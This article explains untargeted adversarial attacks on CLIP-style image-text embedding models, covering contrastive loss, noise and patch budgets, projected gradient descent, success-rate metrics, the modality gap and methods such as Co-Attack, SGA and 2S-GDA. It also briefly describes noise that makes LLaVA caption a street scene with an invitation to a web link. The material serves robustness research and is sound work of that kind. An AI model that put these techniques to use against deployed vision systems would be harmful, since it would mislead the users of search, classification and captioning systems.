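# Untargeted attacks that push images and their texts apart in a shared embedding space

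## How images and texts share one space, and what an untargeted attack changes

A shared embedding space is a vector space into which a model maps both images and texts so that they can be compared. Many image search systems, chatbots that accept photographs, and classifiers that take their categories as plain text use one. A photograph of a dog becomes a list of several hundred numbers, and the sentence "a dog on a lawn" becomes another list of the same length. After training, the two lie closer together than the photograph and a sentence about a bus. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021.

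As with other neural networks, an attacker can mislead these models by altering a picture very slightly or covering a corner of it with a small printed square. Either change can move the picture's vector away from the vector of its description. The attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong result.

### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built the image encoder as either a convolutional network or a Vision Transformer, and the text encoder as a Transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A linear projection at the end of each encoder gives image and text vectors the same number of dimensions, and CLIP then scales every vector to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, the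 cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

The model learns to place images of dogs near the word "dog" only through training, on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict each caption word for word. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words occur. They then switched to an easier task, matching whole texts to images, which was four times as efficient as the simpler network's task.

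The matching works on batches. From N pairs one can form N × N combinations of an image with a text, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. Training raises the cosines of the real ones and lowers the others. Here is a batch of three, with invented cosines:

| | "a dog on a lawn" | "a red bus" | "a slice of pizza" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| photo of the bus | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
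| photo of the pizza | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Divide each cosine by a number called the temperature, here 0.1, and take the exponential. The dog photo's row becomes 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, so its own caption has 84% of the total, and the loss for the row is the negative logarithm of that share, 0.17. The first column runs the comparison the other way, from the caption to the photos: the share is 82% and the loss 0.20. The loss of the batch is the mean of all six such terms, about 0.20. Blind guessing among three would give 1.10. In symbols, with $s_{jk}$ for the cosine between image $j$ and text $k$ and $\tau$ for the temperature:

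$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

OpenAI's batches held 32,768 image-text pairs, so every training step compared more than a billion combinations. The temperature was learned, starting at 0.07, and the team stopped it from falling below 0.01.

A loss of this type is called a contrastive objective because it compares the similarity of one pair with the similarities of other pairs rather than with a fixed value. Adding 0.2 to every entry in the table leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't force an image and its text to have the same vector, and in trained models the image vectors and text vectors occupy two separate regions of the space (the modality gap).

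### Classification, search and captions

Zero-shot classification uses no labelled training examples for the task. A program writes one sentence per category, by default "A photo of a {label}.", computes a vector for each sentence, and picks the category whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet correctly this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. The sentence vectors stay the same for every image, so an attacker who can change only the image can move only the image's vector.

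Text retrieval takes an image as the query and ranks candidate texts by cosine similarity, while image retrieval takes a text as the query and ranks candidate images. An altered photograph is the query in text retrieval. In image retrieval it is one of the candidates, and its caption will retrieve another image ahead of it if that image has a higher cosine similarity with the caption.

Captioning uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, and it involves no ranking. The captions come from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers usually build such a model by freezing a trained image encoder and training a connection between it and a large language model. The connection may be a projection layer or cross-attention, a mechanism through which the language model draws on the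 image vectors while it writes. Two widely studied open models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use the image encoder of the same CLIP model. The language model receives the image vectors before they are scaled to length 1, so their length can matter as well as their direction. An attack computed on cosines affects the caption only by changing those vectors.

### What counts as a successful change

Suppose someone alters the dog photo so that its three cosines become 0.05, 0.15 and 0.02. The dog caption's share falls from 84% to 22%, the bus caption's share rises to 61%, and a text search returns the bus. Classification and retrieval fail only when another candidate scores higher than the right one, so moving the photo away from its caption is not always enough. If all three cosines had fallen by 0.25 instead, the dog caption would have kept its 84% share and its first place.

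Schlarmann and colleagues define the untargeted goal for classification as finding an image $z$, within a permitted distance of the original $x$, whose highest-scoring category is not the true one. A targeted attack aims at one chosen result. In one of their targeted examples, changes too faint to notice make LLaVA caption a busy street with an invitation to visit a web link.

The attacker needs a quantity to optimise, but it does not have to be a direct measure of failure. For untargeted attacks, *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) uses an image-only term, minimising the cosine similarity between the altered and original images without using the caption. For targeted attacks, it maximises the cosine similarity between the altered image and a text the attacker chooses. A cross-modal term moves the image vector away from the vector of its paired text, which may be a caption,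 label prompt or instruction. Many attacks add the image-only and cross-modal terms together, and some make the cross-modal term contrastive by maximising CLIP's own training loss.

### Noise, patches and their budgets

An attacker who can change anything in a picture could replace a dog with a bus, which would prove nothing about the model. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. For noise, this is usually a limit on each colour value. Digital images store red, green and blue as numbers from 0 to 255, and a budget of 12/255 lets each number change by at most 12. An attack may therefore change all 150,528 values in a picture 224 pixels square by the full 12. In mathematical notation, the limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which bounds the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the noise $\delta$ by the budget $\epsilon$.

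The allowed size of the image perturbation differs with the task. Schlarmann and colleagues test with 2/255 and 4/255, computing new noise for each image. In *One Perturbation is Enough*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) allow 12/255 for a single pattern applied to all images. Their attack, C-PGC, also replaces one word of the text, so its success rates measure the combined effect of changing the image and the text.

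A patch works differently. It replaces a small part of the image completely and leaves the rest alone, and the budget is its area. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCLIP*, write this with a mask $m$, a grid of the same size as the image that holds 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere:

$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m$$

The sign $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where the mask is 0, the formula returns the original pixel of $x$, and where it is 1, it returns the pixel of the patch $p$. Zhou and colleagues limit the patch to 3% of the image's area and put it in the bottom right corner. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the patch is roughly 39 by 39 pixels. Anyone can see it, but it is more practical than noise because an attacker could print it and stick it on an object.

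Both kinds of change can be per-image or universal. Per-image noise has to be computed anew for each picture, while a universal pattern is computed once and then added to new pictures. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether one fixed pattern $v$ could change a classifier's label for most pictures. The size of $v$ had to stay below a limit $\xi$, and adding it had to change the label of a randomly drawn image with probability at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is a tolerated failure rate, not noise). With $\xi$ set to 10 on the scale of 255, patterns computed from 10,000 images changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new ones, depending on which of six classifiers was attacked.

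### Projected gradient descent

The basic method for computing a perturbation is projected gradient descent, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the form that later work mostly follows. Applied to a shared embedding space, it goes like this:

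1. Start from the original image plus random noise inside the budget.
2. Run the image encoder and compute the quantity to be raised, for instance the negative of the cosine with the paired text.
3. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient, which tells for each colour value whether a small increase would raise or lower that quantity.
4. Move every colour value by the same small step in the direction that raises it. Only the sign of the gradient counts here, not its size.
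5. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed one. This is the projection. Then go back to step 2.

As a formula, with step size $\alpha$, the quantity $J$ and the projection $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x^{t})\right)\right)$$

Take a colour value of 100 and a budget of 12, so that anything from 88 to 112 is allowed. If the value has reached 111 and the next step adds 2, the projection brings 113 back to 112. (The name speaks of descent although the procedure climbs; it descends on the negative of $J$.)

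The older fast gradient sign method takes a single large step. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), researchers later found that it underestimates how vulnerable networks are. Many small steps do better because the gradient changes along the way. It is less clear how close they come to the worst possible perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together, although the perturbations pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. There seem to be a great many different solutions of about equal strength. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better ones, but could not rule out rare exceptions. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, not embedding models.

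The procedure needs only a small change to produce a universal pattern. Huang and colleagues average the quantity over a batch of images and update one shared pattern, in steps of 0.5/255 within a budget of 12/255. For a patch, the updates change only the pixels under the mask. AdvCLIP and C-PGC instead train a second network, a generator, that outputs the patch or pattern.

### Access to the model

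Step 3 requires the model's parameters, which an attacker may not have. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Papers on CLIP use "white-box" more loosely, to mean that the attacker has access to the parameters.

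Without that access, an attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim model. The attacker can instead send the victim model many queries, but Huang and colleagues consider that this takes more resources and is easier to notice.

For CLIP, the boundary is less firm than it sounds because OpenAI released the parameters, so an attacker can download the encoder behind any product that uses it unchanged. Zhou and colleagues call their setting quasi-black-box, meaning that the attacker has the encoder but knows neither the task a user has built on it nor the data. In NIST's terms, this is gray-box.

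### How studies measure the damage

Recall at 1 is the share of queries whose top result is correct. Recall at 5 and recall at 10 are the shares with a correct result in the top 5 and top 10.

Mean average precision suits collections in which a query has many right answers. At each right answer in a query's ranked list, we calculate the fraction of results up to and including that rank that are right, then average these fractions. A query whose right answers are at ranks 1 and 3 scores (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all queries. It depends on the whole ranked list, whereas recall at 1 depends only on the top result.

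Captions are usually scored with CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), which was designed to measure how well a caption agrees with several human descriptions of the same image. It breaks each caption into phrases of one to four words, gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the collection, and averages the cosines between the machine caption's weighted phrases and those of each human caption. These cosines compare phrase counts, not CLIP's vectors. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) adopted a variant that penalises differences in length and multiplies the result by 10. Attack papers commonly multiply that figure by a further 100, so the scale runs to 1,000 and scores above 100 are not errors.

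CIDEr rewards typical wording, so a captioning model can score higher than people without describing pictures better. When Chen and colleagues scored an additional human caption per image against five others, people reached 0.854, or 85.4 on the printed scale. BLIP, a captioning model, scores 133.3 on unaltered images in the tests of Fang and colleagues. The two sets of test images were different, but the gap is large. A fall in CIDEr after an attack shows that captions have moved away from what people usually write, but it doesn't show whether they have become false or merely vague.

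Attack success rate is the most frequent number in this literature and the least uniform. Imagine 1,000 queries, of which a model answers 600 correctly. After an attack, 480 of those 600 fail, and 30 queries that failed before come out right by luck, which leaves 150 correct answers. Three published formulas, applied to these same counts, give three rates:

| Work | Definition of attack success rate | Result |
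|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (AdvCLIP) | score before the attack minus score after it | 45 points |
| Huang and colleagues (X-Transfer) | the same drop, divided by the score before | 75% |
| Fang and colleagues (C-PGC) | share of originally correct pairs that fail | 80% |

AdvCLIP's retrieval rate measures the drop in mean average precision, while C-PGC's counts failures at recall at 1, and no formula converts one into the other. AdvCLIP's rate also can't exceed the model's original score, so a rate of 45 against a model that starts at 50 means almost total failure. The rate can even be negative if an attack happens to improve the results. AdvCLIP's 45 and C-PGC's 80 therefore don't show that the second attack is nearly twice as strong.

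## What the geometry predicts

The most direct attack on a shared embedding space lowers the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption as far as the perturbation budget allows. Whether the model then makes a mistake depends on which way the image vector moves, so a small drop in similarity can cause a mistake when a larger drop in another direction does not.

### The plain objective

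Let $f$ be the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder, $x$ the image, $t$ its paired text and $\delta$ the noise. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(t)\big)$$

To make CLIP more robust, developers often retrain its image encoder on images altered with the same formula, using a template such as "A photo of a dog" as the text, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*.

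Some papers speak of increasing the distance between the two vectors instead. For vectors $u$ and $w$ of length 1, that is the same aim:

$$\|u-w\|^2 = \|u\|^2+\|w\|^2-2\,u\cdot w = 2-2\cos(u,w)$$

A cosine of 0.48 corresponds to a squared distance of 1.04, and a cosine of −1 to the maximum of 4.

To lower the cosine, the attacker needs its gradient with respect to the image vector. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, derive it for training, where the aim is to raise the cosine. The attacker goes the opposite way. With $u$ for the unscaled image vector and hats for vectors scaled to length 1:

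$$\nabla_u \cos(u,w) = \frac{1}{\|u\|}\big(\hat w - \cos(u,w)\,\hat u\big)$$

The bracket is the text vector minus its component parallel to the image vector. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the image vector, and a small step along it turns the image vector without changing its length. If $\varphi$ is the angle between image and text, the size of the gradient is $\sin\varphi/\|u\|$. A photo and caption with a cosine of 0.30 are 73° apart, where the sine is 0.95, so the attack starts with a gradient at about 95% of its maximum size for that $\|u\|$.

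Before any noise is added, the gradient of an image-only term is zero, because the altered and original image vectors coincide and the angle between them is zero. The random noise at the start of projected gradient descent moves the search away from this point.

The analysis above describes movements of the image vector, but the attacker can change only the pixels. The gradient with respect to the pixels is the expression above multiplied by the transposed Jacobian of the encoder. The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each colour value affects each coordinate of the image vector. The geometry determines which movements would cause an error, but experiments are needed to find out which of them faint noise can produce.

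### A large fall that changes nothing

Take a space with three dimensions and two texts, the right one $t_1=(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$ and a wrong one $t_2=(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$. The image is at $v=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$. All three vectors have length 1, so the dot products are cosines. Here are two places to which an attacker might move the image:

| Image vector | Cosine with $t_1$ (right) | Cosine with $t_2$ (wrong) | Angle moved | First in the ranking |
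|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0), the original | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0° | right text |
| (0.48, 0.36, −0.8) | −0.352 | −0.424 | 53° | right text |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.36 | 0.48 | 16° | wrong text |

The first move lowers the cosine with the right text by 0.832 but does not change the ranking, because the cosine with the wrong text also falls. The second move reverses the ranking, although it lowers the cosine with the right text by just 0.12.

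Both texts have 0.8 as their third coordinate. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the image's third coordinate lowers both dot products by $0.8\lambda$, and scaling the result back to length 1 divides both by the same positive number, so neither step changes which is larger. The same holds for any number of texts and any direction in which they all have the same component. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, prove this in general for distances: if all the vectors of one kind shift together, at a right angle to every difference between them, each vector of the other kind keeps the same nearest neighbour.

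An attacker who follows the plain gradient from $v$ makes neither of the moves in the table. The direction that lowers the cosine with $t_1$ fastest is (−0.216, 0.288, −0.8), so most of the movement is in the third coordinate, where it does not help change the ranking. The wrong text ties with the right one after 19° of rotation, compared with 8° by the shortest route. With no limit on the attack, it would always carry the image vector to $-t_1$, where the right text has a cosine of −1 and ranks below every other text. But a budget may run out between 8° and 19°, before the plain attack reaches a tie that the shortest route would have reached.

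A contrastive objective avoids the waste, because a constant $c$ added to all similarities cancels out of it, as a factor $e^{c/\tau}$ in both numerator and denominator. The attacker raises the loss for the image's row of the similarity table, and the gradient of that loss is

$$\frac{1}{\tau\,\|u\|}\Big[\sum_k p_k\,(\hat w_k-\hat w_1)\Big]_{\perp u}$$

Here $p_k$ is text $k$'s share of the row's total, $\hat w_1$ is the paired text, and $\perp u$ means that only the part perpendicular to the image vector counts. The gradient contains only differences between texts, so whatever the texts have in common drops out. In the example, the gradient's third coordinate is zero, and the attack takes the 8° route. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the wrong text's share is about six in a million, which makes the gradient very small, but this doesn't affect steps that use only its sign.

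At the same temperature, the first move in the table has little effect. The rescaling narrows the right text's lead from 0.12 to 0.072, but that text's share of the total falls only from 99.999% to 99.93%. After the second move, its share is below 0.001%.

### Which tasks depend on the ranking

A shift away from all texts together leaves the answers of zero-shot classification and text retrieval alone.

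The same shift can matter in image retrieval, where images are ranked against one text. If all the cosines of the dog photo from the batch of three fall by 0.25, its cosine with the caption "a dog on a lawn" is now 0.05. The pizza photo's cosine with that caption is 0.10, so a search with the caption no longer returns the dog photo. If the attacker lowers the cosines of every image in the collection by the same amount, as a universal perturbation might, the search returns the dog photo again. An attack can therefore have quite different success rates in text retrieval and image retrieval, and its rate in image retrieval depends on whether the competing images are also perturbed.

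Captioning and some other tasks use the image vector directly. A classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors has its own boundaries in the space, which may be unrelated to the directions of the text vectors. A shift that changes no rankings could still move an image across such a boundary, or give the language model that writes the captions an input unlike any in its training. Zhou and colleagues describe an altered photo of a dog that has moved far enough among the images for a classifier to label it a cat, although a text search still returns captions about dogs.

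Some models, such as ALBEF and TCL, fall in between. They pick a shortlist by similarity and then rank it with a further encoder that processes image and text together, according to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) in *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. An attack can make them fail at either stage.

### The modality gap

The third coordinate of the example, which is 0.8 for the texts and 0 for the image, is a simplified version of a gap that occurs in real models. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) computed CLIP's vectors for 5,000 photographs and their captions. The mean image vector and the mean text vector were 0.82 apart, in a space where two vectors can be at most 2 apart. They called this separation the modality gap and also found it in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

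Liang and colleagues attribute the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors to both initialization and training. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In a ResNet with random weights, the vectors of two inputs had an average cosine of 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights start in different cones, and the contrastive loss then keeps them apart. When Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other, the loss rose at the model's own temperature of 0.01 but fell at higher temperatures. They also trained CLIP from scratch twice. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 with ordinary initialization, and from 0.04 to 0.75 when they had almost removed it before training, so training alone produced more than half of the usual gap.

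Researchers still disagree about the cause of the modality gap. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, simulated a case without any of the previously proposed causes, still found a gap after training, and suggested calling it the "contrastive gap". Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, also found a gap with only one modality. They gave two encoders the same architecture and starting weights, and fed them two distorted views of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the centres of the two sets of vectors ended up 0.75 apart. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, they were about 0.07 apart. They argue that a model can never rank every pair correctly, and that a low temperature makes each error add heavily to the loss. Moving all the similarities closer to their mean lowers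 the loss without correcting any errors.

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, look for the cause of the gap in the data. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, so the image encoder cannot determine which parts it should match. In their experiments with synthetic digits, captions that named more of a digit's attributes gave a smaller gap, and training with complete captions closed an initially large gap. CLIP models trained on web images also had a larger gap when the team cut half or three quarters of each caption. This fits fairly well with the account of Mager and colleagues, since incomplete captions are one reason a model cannot rank every pair correctly.

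The theoretical papers are harder to reconcile. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that the contrastive loss is lowest when there is no gap, even when cones confine the vectors. In their analysis, a gap remains only if images and texts collapse into different subspaces with fewer dimensions. Chowers and colleagues, answering an earlier paper that also named collapse as the cause, argue that collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient. In their simulations, vectors that start out spread equally in all directions still end up with a gap. The papers may disagree partly because Yi and colleagues calculate where the loss is lowest, while Chowers and colleagues follow the path of gradient descent. On that path, training first removes the variation along the line between the two clusters. Matching images and texts in the remaining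 directions can then bring the loss close to zero, which leaves little gradient to pull the clusters together.

The gap's shape matters more to an attacker than its origin. If Chowers and colleagues are right, the gap is perpendicular to the differences among the texts, so moving along it changes no ranking. Measurements on real models agree with this only roughly. When Liang and colleagues widened CLIP's gap from 0.82 to 0.97 in a test on face photographs, top-1 accuracy fell by only 0.0008. Schrodi and colleagues found that two of CLIP's several hundred coordinates were enough to tell images from texts without error. But when they set the coordinates that differed most between images and texts to zero and rescaled the vectors, accuracy dropped sharply, so those coordinates also carry information that the rankings need.

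### Does the gap make a cross-modal term insufficient?

Yang and colleagues, whose universal attack is called DO-UAP, argue that the cross-modal term alone is not enough. In their account, an image $v$ lies in a region of images with a similar meaning. An attack that uses only the cross-modal term moves $v$ away from its paired text $t$ until the two no longer match, but the altered image may remain inside the region. A second text $\hat t$ that also describes the original image then still matches the altered image, and retrieval succeeds. An image-only term would push the altered image out of the region. Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the modality gap, and state that without a gap the cross-modal term would be good enough.

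The second text does all the work in this argument, and a small example without any gap shows it. Place four images on a circle, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and give each of them two captions, 20° to either side. The mean of the images and the mean of the texts both lie at the centre of the circle, so the gap is exactly zero. Now rotate the first image by 30°, away from its caption at 20°:

- Its cosine with that caption falls from 0.94 to 0.64.
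- Its cosine with its other caption, at −20°, rises from 0.94 to 0.98.
- The nearest caption of another image, at −70°, has a cosine of 0.77.

A text search still returns a correct caption. If each image keeps only its caption at +20°, the gap is still zero, but the same 30° rotation now causes an error because a wrong caption has a similarity of 0.77 and the correct one 0.64. The cross-modal term is insufficient in the first case because the image has two valid captions. Multiple valid captions are normal in the literature. Flickr30K and MSCOCO, the two collections most used for retrieval, have about five captions per image, and any of them counts as correct.

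Wasting movement on a coordinate that all texts share, as the attack did in the earlier example, doesn't require a gap either. If the image starts at (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), level with the texts in the third coordinate, its cosines with them are 0.928 and 0.856. Moving it to (0.8, 0.6, 0) lowers them to 0.48 and 0.36, again with no change in the ranking. The texts only have to share a component, as they do in CLIP, where Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between the vectors of different captions. Besides, Yang and colleagues use the attacked model's training loss as their cross-modal term. For CLIP that loss is contrastive, so a shift common to all the cosines cancels out.

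Their practical advice may still be sound. An image usually lies among its captions, so moving away from the image tends to increase the distance from all of them, whereas moving away from one caption can mean approaching another. Yang and colleagues also report that the attack is weaker without the image-only term, but we can't tell from that result whether the gap or the additional captions made the difference. The image-only term has its own weakness, as the example of the dog that a classifier takes for a cat illustrates, so Zhou and colleagues combine both terms with a third that changes which samples are neighbours.

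Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the role of additional captions. They altered images of six animal classes from ImageNet to lower their cosine similarity with a single template, "A photo of a {label}", and succeeded in every case. They then scored the same images against descriptions written by a language model, such as one comparing a platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill. This score fell for only 64.8% of the images, and for 28.6% with a method that compares such descriptions with separate parts of the picture. In both tests, the score rose for the remaining images, so the attack had strengthened CLIP's match between those images and the correct animal.

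All the tests used the same encoders and therefore had the same gap, so the gap can't explain why the figures differ. The 64.8% also suggests that the attack doesn't simply move images away from all texts, because then nearly every score would have fallen. The 28.6% is weaker evidence because its method also changes the image side of the comparison. Both figures count how often a score fell, and a lower score doesn't always produce a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute their altered images against the average of many descriptions.

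### Would a smaller gap protect the model?

Chowers and colleagues connect the gap with robustness, which they define as the probability that a vector keeps its nearest neighbour when noise is added to the vectors of the other kind. The boundary between two captions is a plane halfway between them. Noise in the captions tilts this plane slightly, which moves the boundary very little near the captions but a long way near a distant image. They prove that moving the two kinds of vectors closer together along the gap makes a change of neighbour less likely.

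One method improves robustness without retraining. It shifts all text vectors towards the images, after removing any part of the shift that lies in a direction in which the texts differ. In tests with random noise, accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same and robustness rose in every model tested. The shift also helped when the vectors were rounded to save memory and when the texts were reworded.

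The theory predicts that a shift at a right angle to the differences between texts gives no benefit against adversarial images. The theorem showing that clean accuracy stays constant applies to every image vector, including those of altered images, so an altered image has the same nearest text before and after the shift. If it fooled a zero-shot classifier before, it still does. The shift also doesn't make the attack harder, because it leaves the distance from an image to each decision boundary unchanged.

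Closing the gap by retraining changes the encoder, and therefore the movements that noise can cause. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a loss in which some of the wrong answers for an image are other images instead of texts. Using images for just 1% of the wrong answers reduced the distance between the centres from 0.88 to 0.12. Recall at 1 for text retrieval stayed at 75.8%, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 54.0%, compared with 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. These results are for unaltered images, and the geometry alone doesn't predict whether the retrained model would be more or less resistant to altered ones. The size of the gap also doesn't reliably indicate how well a model separates right from wrong texts. When Mager and colleagues instead raised the temperature to 0.70, the gap almost vanished, but accuracy on ImageNet fell to 15.5%.

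## Experiments that alter one image at a time

In the simplest experiments, researchers with full access to a model compute noise for one image and check whether the model still gives the correct output for that image. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) built an attack of this kind, called Co-Attack, in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. They knew of no earlier attack designed for vision-language pre-training models.

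### Two changes that can cancel out

Co-Attack alters both the image and its caption. If the two changes are computed separately, the pair can still match even when noise moves the image vector away from its original position and a replaced word does the same to the caption vector. For example, suppose an image is at 0° on a circle and its caption is at 20°. Turning both by 30° in the same direction leaves the angle between them at 20°, while turning them away from each other increases it to 80°.

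Zhang, Yi and Sang use the term "1+1<1" effect for cases where changing both the image and the text works less well than changing one alone. In their results on visual entailment, the task of deciding whether a text follows from a picture, image noise alone succeeded 77.3% of the time against ALBEF and 72.5% against TCL. Adding a separately chosen word change lowered the rates to 70.6% and 66.5%.

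Co-Attack chooses the word first, because nobody can change a word in small steps along a gradient. It then computes the noise with the altered caption $t'$ already in place. For CLIP, the noise maximises

$$D\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)+\alpha\,D\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(t')\big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, and $\alpha$ is set to 3. The left-hand part is an image-only term and the right-hand part a cross-modal term. Because the cross-modal term uses the altered caption, the image is penalised for following the caption in the same direction. For ALBEF and TCL, both parts can instead compare the joint vectors that these models compute from image and text together. On visual entailment, Co-Attack reached 79.3% and 76.4%, slightly better than noise alone.

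Changes to the image were limited to 2/255, made over ten steps, and changes to the text were limited to one word. On 1,000 test images from Flickr30K, the attack success rate for text retrieval with CLIP's Vision Transformer rose from 64.0% when image and text were changed separately to 73.8% with Co-Attack. The gain was less reliable on ALBEF, where the rate rose from 65.7% to 70.6% on Flickr30K but fell from 60.5% to 58.8% on MSCOCO. When the team varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 5, the attack was weakest at 0, which leaves only the image term, and about equally strong from 1 upwards.

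### Several captions and five image sizes

Co-Attack moves an image away from one caption, but each photo in Flickr30K has five. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, measured how much this matters. Of the images that Co-Attack altered using ALBEF, 89.6% no longer matched the caption used in the attack, but 9% still matched another of their captions, so only 80.6% matched none. For a single image, the caption most affected by the attack ranked around 2,400th in the search results, and the least affected ranked around 600th.

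The problem grew when the team gave the same images to other models. Of those that matched no caption in ALBEF, half matched one of the other captions in TCL, as did 41% to 43% in two CLIP models. Set-level Guidance Attack, or SGA, therefore uses all the captions:

1. Change one word in each of the roughly five captions, so that each moves away from the original image.
2. Compute noise that moves the image away from all the altered captions together. At each step, do this for copies of the image at five sizes, from half to one and a half times the original.
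3. Change the caption once more, this time to move it away from the altered image.

The noise in step 2 minimises a sum of cosines, with $r_s$ for resizing to scale $s$:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{s}\cos\big(f(r_s(x+\delta)),\,g(t_i')\big)$$

For each resized copy of the image, the sum of its cosines with the five captions equals the dot product of its unit vector with the sum of the captions' unit vectors. SGA therefore moves the image away from the average direction of its captions, and moving it away from one caption toward another no longer lowers the total much. The loss has no image-only term. The resized copies show the same content, so they provide more gradients without changing which captions are correct.

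Lu and colleagues compared the attacks on Flickr30K with the same budget as before, 2/255 and one word. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded at recall at 1 in text retrieval, each computed on the model it was tested on:

| Attack | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP, Vision Transformer | CLIP, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, image-only term | 52.5 | 77.9 | 70.9 | 86.5 |
| One word only | 11.6 | 14.5 | 28.3 | 30.4 |
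| Both, computed separately | 65.7 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 91.4 |
| Co-Attack | 77.2 | 77.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 |
| SGA | 97.2 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 99.2 |

These rates are not on the same scale as those of Zhang, Yi and Sang. Noise alone against the same CLIP model scores 56.2 in their paper and 70.9 in the newer one. Their figures are probably percentage-point drops in recall, and the newer ones are probably the share of queries the model had answered correctly before the attack and got wrong after it.

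Co-Attack's joint objective helps on three of the four models but does worse than separate changes on TCL. SGA comes close to complete success on all four. On ALBEF, it also reduces the share of images that move away from one correct caption but match another from 9% to 1%, which is fairly direct evidence that using several captions solves the intended problem. The comparison isn't fully equal despite the shared budget, because SGA runs the image encoder on five copies at every step and so does more computation. The table also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the captions and how much from the image sizes. The team varied each on its own only in tests against a different model, where both helped.

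### From three stages to two

In *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue that SGA's last step partly reverses the effect of the earlier ones. They measured an average cosine similarity between the altered examples and the originals of 0.43 after step 2 and 0.49 after step 3. Their own attack, 2S-GDA, ends after altering the image. Their argument doesn't concern the image noise, because step 3 changes only the text.

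2S-GDA searches more widely for the word to change. It picks the three most influential words in a caption and collects replacements from a language model and from WordNet, a dictionary of related words. It then keeps the one substitution that most weakens the match between the caption and the image. It also resizes copies of the image, as SGA does, and cuts them into blocks, which it shuffles and rotates.

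The tests used Flickr30K and the same four models, but with a budget four times as large, 8/255. With full access, 2S-GDA had a success rate of at least 99.9% for recall at 1. SGA did too when the team ran it with the larger budget, so the two methods differ almost entirely in how well they work on other models. With noise and words computed on ALBEF, 2S-GDA had a success rate of 74.9% for text retrieval on CLIP's Vision Transformer, compared with 63.7% for a version of SGA that also shuffles blocks.

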